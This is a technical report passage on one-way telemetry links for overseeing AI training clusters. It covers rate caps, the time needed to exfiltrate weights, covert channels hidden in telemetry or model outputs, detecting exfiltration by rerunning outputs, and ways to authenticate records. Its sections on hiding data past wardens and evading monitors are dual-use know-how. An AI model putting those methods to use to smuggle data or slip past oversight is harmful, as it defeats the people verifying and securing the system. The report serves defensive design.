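He is right about rules of this kind. But other rules depend on the amount of computing. If states agreed to report or pause all training runs above 10²⁶ operations, an overseer would mostly need a reliable total for each run. Totals also reveal less, and operators already have much of the data. Even a total too crude to prove compliance could expose a discrepancy and help inspectors decide which cluster to visit.

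Detailed evidence may also take longer to arrange. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing clusters within weeks or months, using network taps made from parts already on sale. But Baker and colleagues write that capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning some of the hardware around them, and that taps placed farther away would capture only part of it. An overseer that refused to start without detailed evidence could have no evidence for some time.

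The disagreement makes only a limited difference to the link, because Cankaya's detailed evidence would never cross it. An operator could send the fingerprints and short audit results from his design alongside totals for utilization and power without revealing much more. Most of the extra equipment he proposes, including the taps, the storage and the auditing environment, would be on the operator's side of the diode.

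## How much data must cross the link, and how much could a secure facility allow?

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, sending totals once a minute takes only about 100 bits per second, while sending detailed readings from every chip each second takes about 600 megabits per second. A 10-gigabit data diode could easily carry either. But a thief who took over the detailed feed could send out a terabyte of model weights in a few hours, compared with more than two thousand years over the feed of totals. Security staff are therefore likely to set a limit far below what the diode can carry.

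### What the security designs allow

The draft SL5 standard bans outside connections and also sets a second boundary inside the protected network. Version 0.1 (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single facility, and apply its rate cap to all data leaving an enclave.

Telemetry from a training run would have to cross both boundaries, and the ban on outside connections is the harder obstacle. The enclave's cap looks manageable because an enclave has to send out some results anyway. The draft lists ways to save capacity, such as combining results or removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and an operator could shrink its logs similarly.

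An overseer could avoid the ban by keeping its sensors outside the protected network, such as a meter on the building's power supply. However, the draft also requires equipment that conditions the power so that nobody can learn about the computing from the power lines. This might smooth out some of the fluctuations that a site meter would use to detect training. The overseer could also send drives by courier, which is slow, but the draft already uses encrypted physical media for anything too big for an enclave's cap.

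An exception for oversight is still possible. Thiergart and colleagues invite evidence that could change their requirements and list the size of the cap as an open question. They want AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, so an operator planning such a site now could leave room for an oversight port.

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference datacenters includes data diodes, strict separation between parts of the system, and protocols mathematically proven correct. RAND's summary doesn't specify which way the diodes point. An inference site has to take in requests and send out answers, so it would presumably need links in both directions, but this is a guess.

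The design would fit a training cluster poorly in any case, because its software is fixed and researchers who train models change theirs constantly. RAND acknowledges that the fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, make similar compromises to protect an AI datacenter against a state attacker: "Fixed software, no networking", few people on site, and work that can tolerate delays. (Comer works at RAND.) An oversight feed could also tolerate delays if the overseer didn't need prompt alerts.

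NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is less strict. It says that some high-security sites can limit the rate of data through the gateways where it enters and leaves, but it doesn't suggest a figure. It also argues that audits based on occasional snapshots suit AI datacenters badly, and recommends automatic, real-time logging wherever the site handles data. Following both pieces of advice would produce more logs and leave less capacity to export them. The draft is still consistent, because the logs are mainly for the site's own security team, but the limited capacity would be a problem for an outside overseer.

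Guo and Tomlinson also give a good reason to make the link one-way even for harmless data such as temperatures. These readings often come from the baseboard management controller, a small processor on each server's motherboard. The same processor can install firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) and control how the server starts up, so an attacker who reached it through a two-way link could do the same.

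NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI datacenters still lack established security standards of their own, so there is no official cap to compare an oversight feed against. It is still possible to work out how much data different feeds would need to send.

### A worked example

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, and each chip produces 100 readings of eight bytes (64 bits). The rate needed to export them all is:

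data rate = chips × readings per chip × 64 bits ÷ seconds between readings

One full set of readings is 640 million bits. Sending a set every second requires 640 megabits per second, and sending one every minute requires about 10.7 megabits per second. If the operator adds up each kind of reading across the cluster and sends only the 100 totals every minute, the rate falls to about 107 bits per second.

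The time needed to steal a file over the same link is the file's size divided by the link's data rate. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so stealing it at 640 megabits per second would take 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. The table compares several feeds an overseer might want, including some based on the detection methods described earlier.

| Feed from a 100,000-chip cluster | Rate needed | Time to send 1 terabyte at that rate |
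|---|---|---|
| 100 readings per chip, every second | 640 Mbit/s | 3.5 hours |
| 100 readings per chip, every 5 seconds | 128 Mbit/s | 17 hours |
| 9 readings per chip, every second | 57.6 Mbit/s | 1.6 days |
| 100 readings per chip, every minute | 10.7 Mbit/s | 8.7 days |
| One power meter for the site, 20 readings a second | 1,280 bit/s | 200 years |
| 100 cluster totals, every minute | 107 bit/s | 2,400 years |

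The five-second interval is realistic. According to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025), the Polaris supercomputer records every five seconds how busy its chips and their memory are. The row with nine readings corresponds to the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training.

The site power meter, read as often as in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, needs less than 1/40,000 of the link capacity that Rahman and Tajdari's counters would. It also gives the overseer much less information, since it can't show which chips are training. But if a facility allowed only a few thousand bits per second, a single fast meter would probably be among the best uses of that capacity.

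The fastest probes would produce too much data to export in full. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current to a chip 10 million times a second. Even at two bytes per measurement, measuring every chip this way would produce 16 trillion bits per second, enough to fill 1,600 ten-gigabit diodes. An operator would have to analyze the measurements on site and export only the results.

### What would change the theft times

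The times in the table assume that a thief uses the link's whole capacity and that nobody notices or stops the transfer. If the thief could safely use only 1% of the capacity, the transfer would take 100 times longer, so 3.5 hours would become two weeks and 8.7 days would become more than two years. If the thief used the whole capacity for nearly nine days, an overseer would have a fair chance of noticing that no sensible readings were arriving. With the fastest feed, the theft could be over before anyone had investigated.

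An operator may still prefer to plan for the worst case. Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that protects the weights even if every other defense fails, including theft detection. For that purpose, the right number is the link's full capacity.

The time needed to leak a model's weights is proportional to the model's size. A model with 671 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 1.3 terabytes. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and would leak in about 15 hours over the feed that sends readings from every chip each minute. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, estimates that a model of that size would take over three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. A rate cap chosen for an operator's largest model may therefore do little to protect smaller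 models on the same cluster.

Compression can help either side. A thief might accept a less precise copy of the model that stores each parameter in fewer bits, and halving the bits halves the time needed to send it. The operator can compress the telemetry, which is often repetitive, and then set a lower cap.

Partial theft is the biggest exception. At 107 bits per second, a 32-byte encryption key could leave in under three seconds, and a megabyte of training code in about 21 hours. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets that need protection, because a rival could use them to help build a similar model. They accept that their cap works only because weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where this isn't true.

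### Fingerprints of the cluster's traffic

Hash commitments, which Cankaya and colleagues propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, need a moderate amount of capacity. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long. Suppose network taps watch a link running constantly at 100 gigabits per second, and produce one hash for every megabyte:

- 100 gigabits per second is 12,500 megabytes per second.
- 12,500 hashes of 32 bytes come to 400,000 bytes per second.
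- 400,000 bytes per second is 3.2 megabits per second.

This is about a thirty-thousandth of the traffic. But 3.2 megabits per second is still enough to send out a terabyte in 29 days. Hashes look like random numbers, so the operator can't compress them as it could temperature readings.

Hashing larger blocks would reduce the rate. One hash per gigabyte would need only 3,200 bits per second, and sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 80 years. But when the overseer asks to check even a short message, the auditing equipment would have to process the whole gigabyte that contains it. Signatures would also add some data, though the operator could reduce this by signing many hashes at once.

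The rate depends even more on where the taps are. Suppose the chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, and each server connects to the others through one 100-gigabit link that is always full. Hashing that internal traffic at one hash per megabyte would produce 40 gigabits per second. This is one of the few cases in which a 10-gigabit diode would be too slow.

### What real supercomputers produce

Published figures from large supercomputers suggest that the rate assumed for the fastest feed in the example is somewhat high. The most detailed come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has run two of the world's most powerful machines, Summit and Frontier.

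The Summit supercomputer had 27,756 graphics chips, according to *Long Term Per-Component Power and Thermal Measurements of the OLCF Summit System*. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 100 readings per second from each server throughout 2020. Each server held six graphics chips, so this is about 17 readings per chip per second, a sixth of the number in the example.

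Oak Ridge's engineers losslessly compressed these readings, about 460,000 a second in all, to roughly 1 megabyte per second, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). Scaled up to 100,000 chips, that would be about 29 megabits per second. The same survey reports that a year of the data took up 8.5 terabytes, which implies an average of only about a quarter of a megabyte per second, or about 8 megabits per second for 100,000 chips. Because the two figures don't quite agree, a reasonable range for a cluster of that size would be 8 to 29 megabits per second.

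*Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics*, by Shin, Osborne and colleagues, reports that Frontier produces more, about 537 gigabytes of power and temperature data a day, or 50 megabits per second. Frontier has 9,408 servers with four graphics chips each, according to *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026). At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 130 megabits per second, about a fifth of the 640 megabits per second in the example.

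The whole computing center, including several other systems, handles 4.2 to 4.5 terabytes of operational data a day, or about 400 megabits per second. Its main data streams vary greatly in size.

| Data stream at Oak Ridge | Volume per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Storage system | 3.3 terabytes | 306 Mbit/s |
| Power and temperature of the computing hardware | 537 gigabytes | 50 Mbit/s |
| Network between servers | 32 gigabytes | 3 Mbit/s |
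| System logs and events | 8.6 gigabytes | 0.8 Mbit/s |
| Job manager | 11 megabytes | 1,000 bit/s |

Most of the volume is storage-system data, which an overseer could largely do without. The job manager's records are among the smallest streams and probably among the most useful for oversight. Choosing the right streams to export could therefore save more capacity than taking readings less often.

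Summarizing can reduce the data even more. Oak Ridge's software averages readings over intervals such as 15 seconds, adds information about which job was running, then selects the data for a particular chart or report. In a rough outline of the system, Shin, Osborne and colleagues put raw data at about a terabyte a day and the most refined data at about 10 megabytes. At 10 megabytes a day, sending out a terabyte would take more than 270 years.

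But summarizing can also remove what the overseer most needs. Averages over 15 seconds would erase the rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues look for in a site's power draw, as would the 10-second and one-minute averages in Oak Ridge's public dataset on Summit. If the overseer wants fast readings from one meter and slow readings from everything else, the two sides should write that into their agreement before anyone builds the summarizing software.

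Supercomputers are an imperfect guide to AI clusters. Scientists run many different programs on them, while a frontier training cluster may spend weeks on one job. That should mean fewer job records, but perhaps more detailed logs for each. Simple scaling also assumes that telemetry grows in proportion to the number of chips.

Telemetry tends to grow even without new chips. Adamson, Osborne and colleagues (2023) warn in *STREAM* that the volume of data passing through their system usually rises over time. The abstract gives about 1.3 terabytes a day, less than a third of what Shin, Osborne and colleagues later reported for the same center. An operator with a fixed cap would have to drop some existing telemetry whenever it wanted to add more.

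### Why the cap matters more than the diode's speed

Adamson and colleagues planned for 20 petabytes of telemetry over five years, which they calculated as about 11 terabytes a day, or roughly the capacity of a gigabit network link. A certified 10-gigabit diode could carry that with about a tenth of its capacity. Even Story and den Besten's $70 diode would be almost fast enough for the 640-megabit feed.

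The spare capacity is a risk to the operator because the certified diode, at its full 10 gigabits per second, could carry a terabyte out of the building in about 13 minutes. The operator therefore needs a separate rate cap.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that most secrets people want to protect, such as emails and source code, are small, whereas model weights are very large. A company might therefore be able to cap its servers' total uploads so tightly that even a thief who had taken over every server could not get the weights out. The group adds that upload limits are fairly simple to enforce.

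AI companies already limit outgoing bandwidth in some form. Anthropic lists such controls among the measures it introduced in 2025 to protect model weights from non-state attackers. A state-backed attacker would be more likely to break into the system that enforces the limit, so Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it.

An operator could choose its cap by deciding how long a theft should take:

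rate cap = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable theft time

If stealing a terabyte must take at least a year, the cap is about 250,000 bits per second. The operator could then export two readings from every chip each minute, such as power and utilization, which would need about 213,000 bits per second. If the theft must take ten years, the cap falls to 25,000 bits per second, which is too low for regular readings from each chip but more than enough for summaries. The cluster totals, the fast site meter, and job records scaled up from Oak Ridge's would together need about 4,000 bits per second.

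Ten years may be longer than necessary. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so a theft that took three years might yield a model few people wanted. But a rival state might still want an old model to study its weaknesses, and an operator can't be sure how quickly its weights will lose value.

The cap has to be somewhat higher than the average telemetry rate. Repair data for lost packets might add 20%, and the link also needs spare capacity to catch up after a fault. If the cap is 20% above the normal rate, the sender needs five hours to clear the backlog from a one-hour outage, and with no margin it never catches up. A thief could also use any spare capacity, so the operator has to balance reliability against secrecy.

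A diode that seems too slow for full telemetry could still carry the cluster totals, and its low speed would limit how fast an attacker could steal data. Jones and Bowersox's serial link runs at 9,600 bits per second, which is 90 times what the totals need, but sending a terabyte over it would take at least 26 years. An attacker who took over every computer at both ends still couldn't make the link run much faster than its light sensors allow.

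A cap on the oversight link is useful only if the cluster's other exits are limited about as tightly. A thief could split the weights among several links, so the operator should set one limit on the combined outflow of all links, including the oversight link. Some training clusters could not set such a limit. Guo and Tomlinson describe companies that train one model across several datacenters, and mention that Microsoft connects its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables. The sites must exchange huge amounts of data, perhaps as much as the weights themselves at every synchronization, so a few more megabits per second for an overseer would add very little risk of theft.

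Thiergart and colleagues would forbid such connections between Weight Enclaves, but admit that their rules might make training across several sites infeasible. If operators reject that restriction for commercial reasons, they will find it harder to argue that a small oversight feed is too dangerous.

### Limits on traffic inside a cluster

Some verification proposals also call for limiting bandwidth between servers inside a cluster, to stop people from training large models while still letting them run existing ones. These limits wouldn't cap how much data leaves the cluster.

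Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second. They tested 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second between two servers, a rate at which a terabyte could still pass in less than 12 days, so this limit would not protect the weights well. A cap on data leaving the cluster could protect them better, but it would not prevent training, since even a cluster with no outside connections can train a model.

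Their limit would also be impractical on a cluster that is allowed to train, because they estimate that a reasonable limit would slow training by a factor of perhaps 100. An operator could accept it only on machines reserved for inference, so it might suit a treaty under which states paused large training runs but kept serving existing models.

Some inference might not fit under the limit either. Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly estimate that a group of 72 chips running a large model could produce 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per chip each second. At two bytes per token, that is about 1.4 megabytes per second, above both the limit they tested and the top of their suggested range. Their proposal would let operators who show a need negotiate a higher limit. A higher limit would still block ordinary training, which needs tens of thousands of times more traffic, but would leave more room for training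 methods that communicate less.

Other kinds of training could fit under the limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists largely of inference, and some training methods adjust only a small fraction of a model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either. They also call their software-only version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's own machines.

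An overseer might still want an outward link to check that the internal limit was working. The monitoring software records traffic every 15 seconds. If each of 12,500 servers reported one eight-byte total at that interval, the feed would need about 53,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take nearly five years to leave. Reporting only the servers that exceeded the limit would need far less bandwidth, but the overseer would then have to trust the operator's software to report them.

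## What could leak out through a permitted outbound link?

A data diode that only lets data out cannot stop secrets from leaving through it. Someone who controls the sending computers may be able to hide other information in messages that look like ordinary telemetry. Strict rules about the format and timing of a small feed could probably limit such a leak to tens of bits per second or less. At that rate, stealing a large model would take thousands of years, but stealing an encryption key might take less than a minute.

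*Diodes* (GCSB, 2025), a section of New Zealand's security manual, explains that a diode makes it harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to bring out the data. But a dishonest operator, or an intruder who got in some other way, doesn't face this problem.

### A bill that could carry a message

Lampson (1973) introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers customers who run someone else's program on their private data. The customer wants the program's results but doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a customer can see when a program gives wrong answers, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

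He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program might store data where its owner can read it. It might use a "legitimate channel" such as the bill, which the owner has to receive. Or it might use a covert channel, which isn't meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the speed of a shared computer. Cankaya and colleagues also count information hidden inside legitimate messages as a covert channel, and the term has that broader meaning here.

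Oversight telemetry is similar to the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, since the overseer has to receive it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The leak is removed completely only if the customer determines the bill, as with a purchase order at the vendor's published prices. A hash commitment comes close to this, because anyone who has the original data can compute the one correct value, but nobody outside the cluster can compute what a temperature reading should be.

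Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The US Department of Defense (1985) took this approach in its criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems. It considered a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It found channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and wanted systems to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. The department set these thresholds partly because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users.

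The thresholds are a good precedent for tolerating a small leak, but the speed of a 1985 terminal is a poor guide to the harm a leak can do. Stealing a large model's weights at 100 bits per second would be impractical, but a 32-byte encryption key could leak in just over four minutes even at 1 bit per second. An operator would do better to base its threshold on which secrets the sending computers can reach.

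### Two parties with opposite fears

Arms control negotiators faced this problem during the Cold War. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would transmit facts such as the number of missiles but not their location. Each country therefore had to study how the other's equipment might secretly send forbidden data. If a country hid its missiles among 1,000 silos, ten bits would be enough to identify any one silo.

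In AI oversight, the operator would fear that the overseer's sensors or hash processors might leak its secrets to the overseer. The operator can protect itself fairly well by checking a copy of everything the equipment sends and controlling when each message leaves. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter provides the copy, and a device under the operator's control re-times the hashes.

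The overseer would fear that the operator is doing undeclared work and hiding the results in permitted traffic. A copy of the traffic is less useful here because a false reading can look plausible. The overseer needs some control over the format and timing of the messages, or independent evidence of what the readings should be.

An intruder who wants the weights would hide data in much the same way as a dishonest operator. But if the culprit were an intruder, the operator would be on the overseer's side and could search its own computers for whatever was hiding the data.

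Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile. They worry less about bulk theft through the remaining channels than about an operator doing a lot of secret computing inside the cluster and sending out only a short result. For example, one bit could reveal whether a design works. No realistic limit on the link would stop that, so the overseer would also need to check how the chips were used.

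A telemetry feed is in one way less attractive to smugglers than customer traffic, because the hidden message would end up in the overseer's store and the smuggler would also need someone who could read the feed there or in transit. Publishing the telemetry or sharing it widely would remove this obstacle.

### How large could the leaks be?

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the covert channels that might remain in the traffic of a 200,000-chip inference cluster. The cluster would serve customers over the internet through a gateway that hashes and cleans the traffic.

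| Class of covert channel | Estimate | Treatment in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | About 40 Mbit/s in the worst case | Rerun requests and compare the answers |
| Timing | Up to about 19 bits every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link | Send at a constant rate |
| Ordering | Potentially very high, but no figure | Send in a fixed order |
| Unused message fields | No figure | Overwrite them |
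| Unverifiable values, such as chip temperatures | No figure | Leave them to rules about what may be sent |
| Reported faults | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for suspicious fault rates |

The figure for model outputs assumes that each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token could hide 0.1 bits:

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

A terabyte of weights could leak at that rate in under three days. Fault reports could carry less than a billionth as much data. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in such a cluster and allow 13 bits for each. That is far too slow for stealing weights, but a 32-byte key could leak in about five hours.

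All of these estimates rest on assumptions rather than measurements of a working gateway. The largest assumes that every chip runs at full capacity and that the attacker controls all outputs. The failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, because Cankaya and colleagues found no equivalent data for inference. They write that their design still needs empirical validation.

The estimates also concern customer traffic. A narrow telemetry feed of power readings and chip counts contains no model outputs, so it would lack the largest channel in the table. That channel could return if the feed included text written by a model, for instance in alerts that quote a conversation. This is another reason to export only the time and category of each alert.

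Unverifiable values matter much more in telemetry than in customer traffic. Cankaya and colleagues treat temperatures, fan speeds, power readings and precise timestamps as a minor problem there, and propose rules limiting how much of this data may leave. An oversight feed would consist mostly of such values, so the published estimates are of very little use for judging what could leak through an outbound telemetry link.

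### Rerunning a model to check its outputs

Most of the recent progress concerns model outputs. It would help operators whose clusters also serve customers, and overseers who want to receive a model's test results.

A language model usually chooses each token at random from the likely candidates. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called a seed, so a trusted computer with the same model, request and seed should be able to reproduce the answer. If the two answers differ, somebody may have tampered with the original. But the answers sometimes differ even when nobody has tampered with them, and an attacker can try to make changes that look like these ordinary differences.

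In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested checks that cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum on a model with 30 billion parameters. Cankaya and colleagues derived their figure of 0.1 bits per token from this result. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is much longer than the three days above because they assume about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, whereas the cluster in the other estimate could send roughly 70 times as much.

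A patient attacker might alter so little that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines weak evidence from many answers. Its method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring lasts, provided conditions stay as they were during calibration. This limit matters because 41% to 87% of honest answers in the paper's tests contained at least one token that differed from the rerun.

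The method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew it were harder to catch. The method always detected a leak of about 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on one model, but never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token on another. At 0.030 bits per token, the 200,000-chip cluster could still lose a terabyte in about eight days. But such a cluster could produce 250 answers in a small fraction of a second, so a fairer test would use far more traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking outputs can slow the theft of weights but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

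A better solution would be to stop honest answers from differing at all. They differ largely because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, if a computer keeps only two significant digits, 100 + 4 rounds to 100, and adding another 4 still gives 100. But adding 4 + 4 first and then 100 gives 108, which rounds to 110. AI chips process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. A tiny difference in rounding can then change which token the model picks.

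Engineers can keep the order fixed, but this slows the chips down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the slowdown has shrunk. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab produced identical answers in 1,000 runs of one model, but lost about 61.5% of its throughput (the amount of work done per second). The team behind SGLang, a popular program for running models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes reproducible software for training and inference with "minimal performance overhead".

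The slowdown from making answers reproducible still depends heavily on the system. In tests in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for a reproducible answer could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74% with earlier methods. Their own system fills each batch up to a constant size while it generates answers, and delivers 15% to 324% more throughput than those methods. It guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, so an overseer would need a matching set of chips to check them.

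Some systems designed to give reproducible answers don't always do so. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the reproducible modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. All four configurations gave inconsistent results on one of the two models tested. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs show that its design gives consistent results under stated assumptions, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs and SGLang's reproducible mode.

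Even perfect consistency isn't enough if the only evidence comes from the suspect server. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition while consistently giving wrong answers, so someone still has to rerun a sample on a computer the attacker doesn't control.

### Narrowing a telemetry feed

Nobody outside the cluster can repeat a temperature reading, so telemetry needs simpler defenses. Lampson's advice to restrict the form of the bill is a good start. The earlier feed of 100 cluster totals a minute uses about 107 bits per second because it stores each total in 64 bits, most of which are unnecessary. An average temperature between 0 and 99.9 degrees, to the nearest tenth, has only 1,000 possible values, which fit in 10 bits.

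If similar limits apply to every total and a filter rejects anything else, the readings can carry at most about 17 bits per second. If the overseer needs only five such totals a minute, the maximum falls below 1 bit per second, a rate the Department of Defense considered acceptable in most settings. An attacker could reach the maximum only by replacing every reading with hidden data. Most of the resulting values would look absurd, so a careful attacker would have to send less.

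**Fixed formats** work only if the attacker can't reach the filter, and they must be revised whenever the hardware or software changes. They also require replacing free text in logs with codes from an agreed list. **Aggregation** reduces the number of values further, but the overseer loses detail, such as which chips were busy.

Encryption and signatures complicate the calculation because they add random-looking data. Cankaya and colleagues warn that an operator who can freely choose its encryption keys might hide information in them. They suggest generating random values from numbers that both sides contribute, so that neither side controls the result. The overseer could install its own number generator at the gateway, so it wouldn't need to send anything through the diode.

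**Steady timing** means sending messages of the same size on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is anything to report. This usually uses more bandwidth and adds delay. *NetShaper*, a system that disguises the size and timing of network packets, lets users choose how much of each to accept for more privacy. Telemetry should be affected less than most traffic because readings already arrive on a schedule, and the regular messages can double as heartbeats. Urgent alerts are the main exception, since they would have to wait for the next message. The two sides would also have to reserve space for resending records after an outage.

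**Volume checks** are easy to run. GCSB's manual says agencies "should" monitor how much data crosses a diode, to confirm that it matches expectations and to notice sudden changes, but they "must" choose a diode of the right grade. With steady timing, the expected volume is known exactly. The feed of 100 totals a minute would send about 1.15 megabytes of readings a day, and even a few extra kilobytes would stand out. But a volume check can't detect hidden data that replaces genuine readings, because the total stays the same.

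### What an active warden can and can't remove

An active warden is a device that rewrites traffic and changes its timing to remove hidden information. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish it from a passive warden, which only watches. Postal censors did the same job by hand. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the original wording carried a hidden message.

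A warden's main limitation is that it can safely change only what doesn't affect a message's meaning. It can overwrite an unused field, put messages in a standard order or send them at fixed times. It could round a temperature from 61.3 degrees to 61, but it can't tell whether the true temperature was 58. A warden would help most with timing, ordering and unused fields, and much less with values it can't verify.

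Wardens have often slowed networks down. Xing, Kang and Chen describe this in *NetWarden* as a serious barrier to using wardens on fast connections, and they avoid much of the slowdown by running theirs on programmable network hardware. Cankaya and colleagues reached only about 39 megabits per second in a software simulation of their warden. That would be far too slow for a large cluster's customer traffic, but more than enough for summaries.

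Each defense also tends to work against only one way of hiding data. *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* (Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione, 2025) gives this as the reason general protection is hard to design. A telemetry feed should be easier to protect than ordinary traffic, because the two sides can design the messages from scratch with almost no unused fields, and the warden doesn't have to keep thousands of two-way connections working. The two sides would still need several defenses together. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) advises against relying on a single appliance to eliminate the risk of moving data between networks.

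Some measures that suit customer traffic would damage telemetry. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden could obscure messages in reported faults by adding fake failures that look just like real ones. A fake failure might only make a customer repeat a request, but it would give an overseer false evidence about the cluster. Comparing the fault reports with repair records and replacement parts would be better.

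### Leaks that bypass the link

Information could also leave by physical routes that don't use the link. MIRI estimates that shielding, sensors and inspections could limit these leaks to around kilobits per second, using parts that add up to less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The estimate comes from a three-week review of published research, so it needs testing in a real building.

If it is roughly right, a dishonest operator might get more data out through the walls than through a feed of cluster totals. Cutting that feed from 100 bits per second to 10 would then do little to stop the operator from smuggling out results. It would still help against an intruder who had taken over some of the cluster's computers but had no equipment near the building. Neither limit offers much protection for short secrets such as encryption keys, which the operator would do better to keep off any computer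 that can write to the link.

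## How could the receiver know that the data are true and complete?

A data diode delivers a false log as reliably as a true one, so the overseer needs other ways to detect bad telemetry. Telemetry can mislead in several ways, each needing a different remedy. Altered records have changed since the sensor produced them, for example from 900 kilowatts to 300. Missing records never arrive. Replayed records are genuine but old, such as last week's readings from an idle cluster. The hardest case is activity that no sensor measured, perhaps because the chips doing the work draw power through an unmetered cable. Every record may then be accurate, but the data are still incomplete.

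| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made inside the sensor | Changes made after signing | Missing records, old records, false readings |
| Sequence numbers and chained records | Gaps, repeats and later rewriting | A feed that simply stops, false readings |
| Trusted clock | Old records presented as new | False readings |
| Tamper-evident housing | Someone opening the sensor | Interference with whatever the sensor measures |
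| Independent measurement | False readings and unmetered activity | Anything smaller than the margin of error |

### Signing, chaining and cross-checking records

A sensor can sign each record with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The overseer checks the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't help anyone make new signatures. If someone changes a reading from 900 to 300 after signing, the check fails.

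One-way links make keys harder to manage. Two computers on the internet can exchange keys when they connect, but a sensor behind an outward-facing diode can't receive anything from the overseer. An inspector would have to record the sensor's public key while installing it, and come back to replace the keys if the operator might have extracted the private one.

Signing should also happen close to the measurement, because whoever controls a computer between the sensor and the signer can change the record before it is signed. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan for a trial system by the company Lucid Computing, puts the signer on a board that starts up before the rest of the server. The board checks the server's firmware and signs the server's power readings, which should keep the server's ordinary software from altering them.

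Signed sequence numbers would show that record 42 is missing, but not what it contained. The sensor can also chain its records by including in each one a hash of the one before. If record 42 gets lost on the fiber and record 43 arrives, the operator can resend record 42 from its buffer, or deliver it on a drive a week later, and the overseer can confirm that its hash matches the one in record 43. Chaining therefore makes accidental losses much less troublesome, though an operator who can't produce the missing record would have to explain why.

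Chaining also limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief could sign new false records but couldn't replace last month's, because the overseer already holds later records that depend on them. The overseer can't tell from the chain whether the newest records are missing, so it still needs heartbeats. For network taps, Cankaya raises the possibility of signing a running summary of all the fingerprints so far. If the operator dropped some fingerprints before they reached the overseer, the next summary wouldn't match what the overseer had received.

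None of this helps if the original reading was wrong. The box that nuclear inspectors tested in England would have signed the wrong weight if someone had rigged the scale. Tamper-evident housings make it riskier to interfere with the sensor, but Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable state. He treats seals as one layer of defense and wants cameras, sensors or vetted guards to watch the equipment as well.

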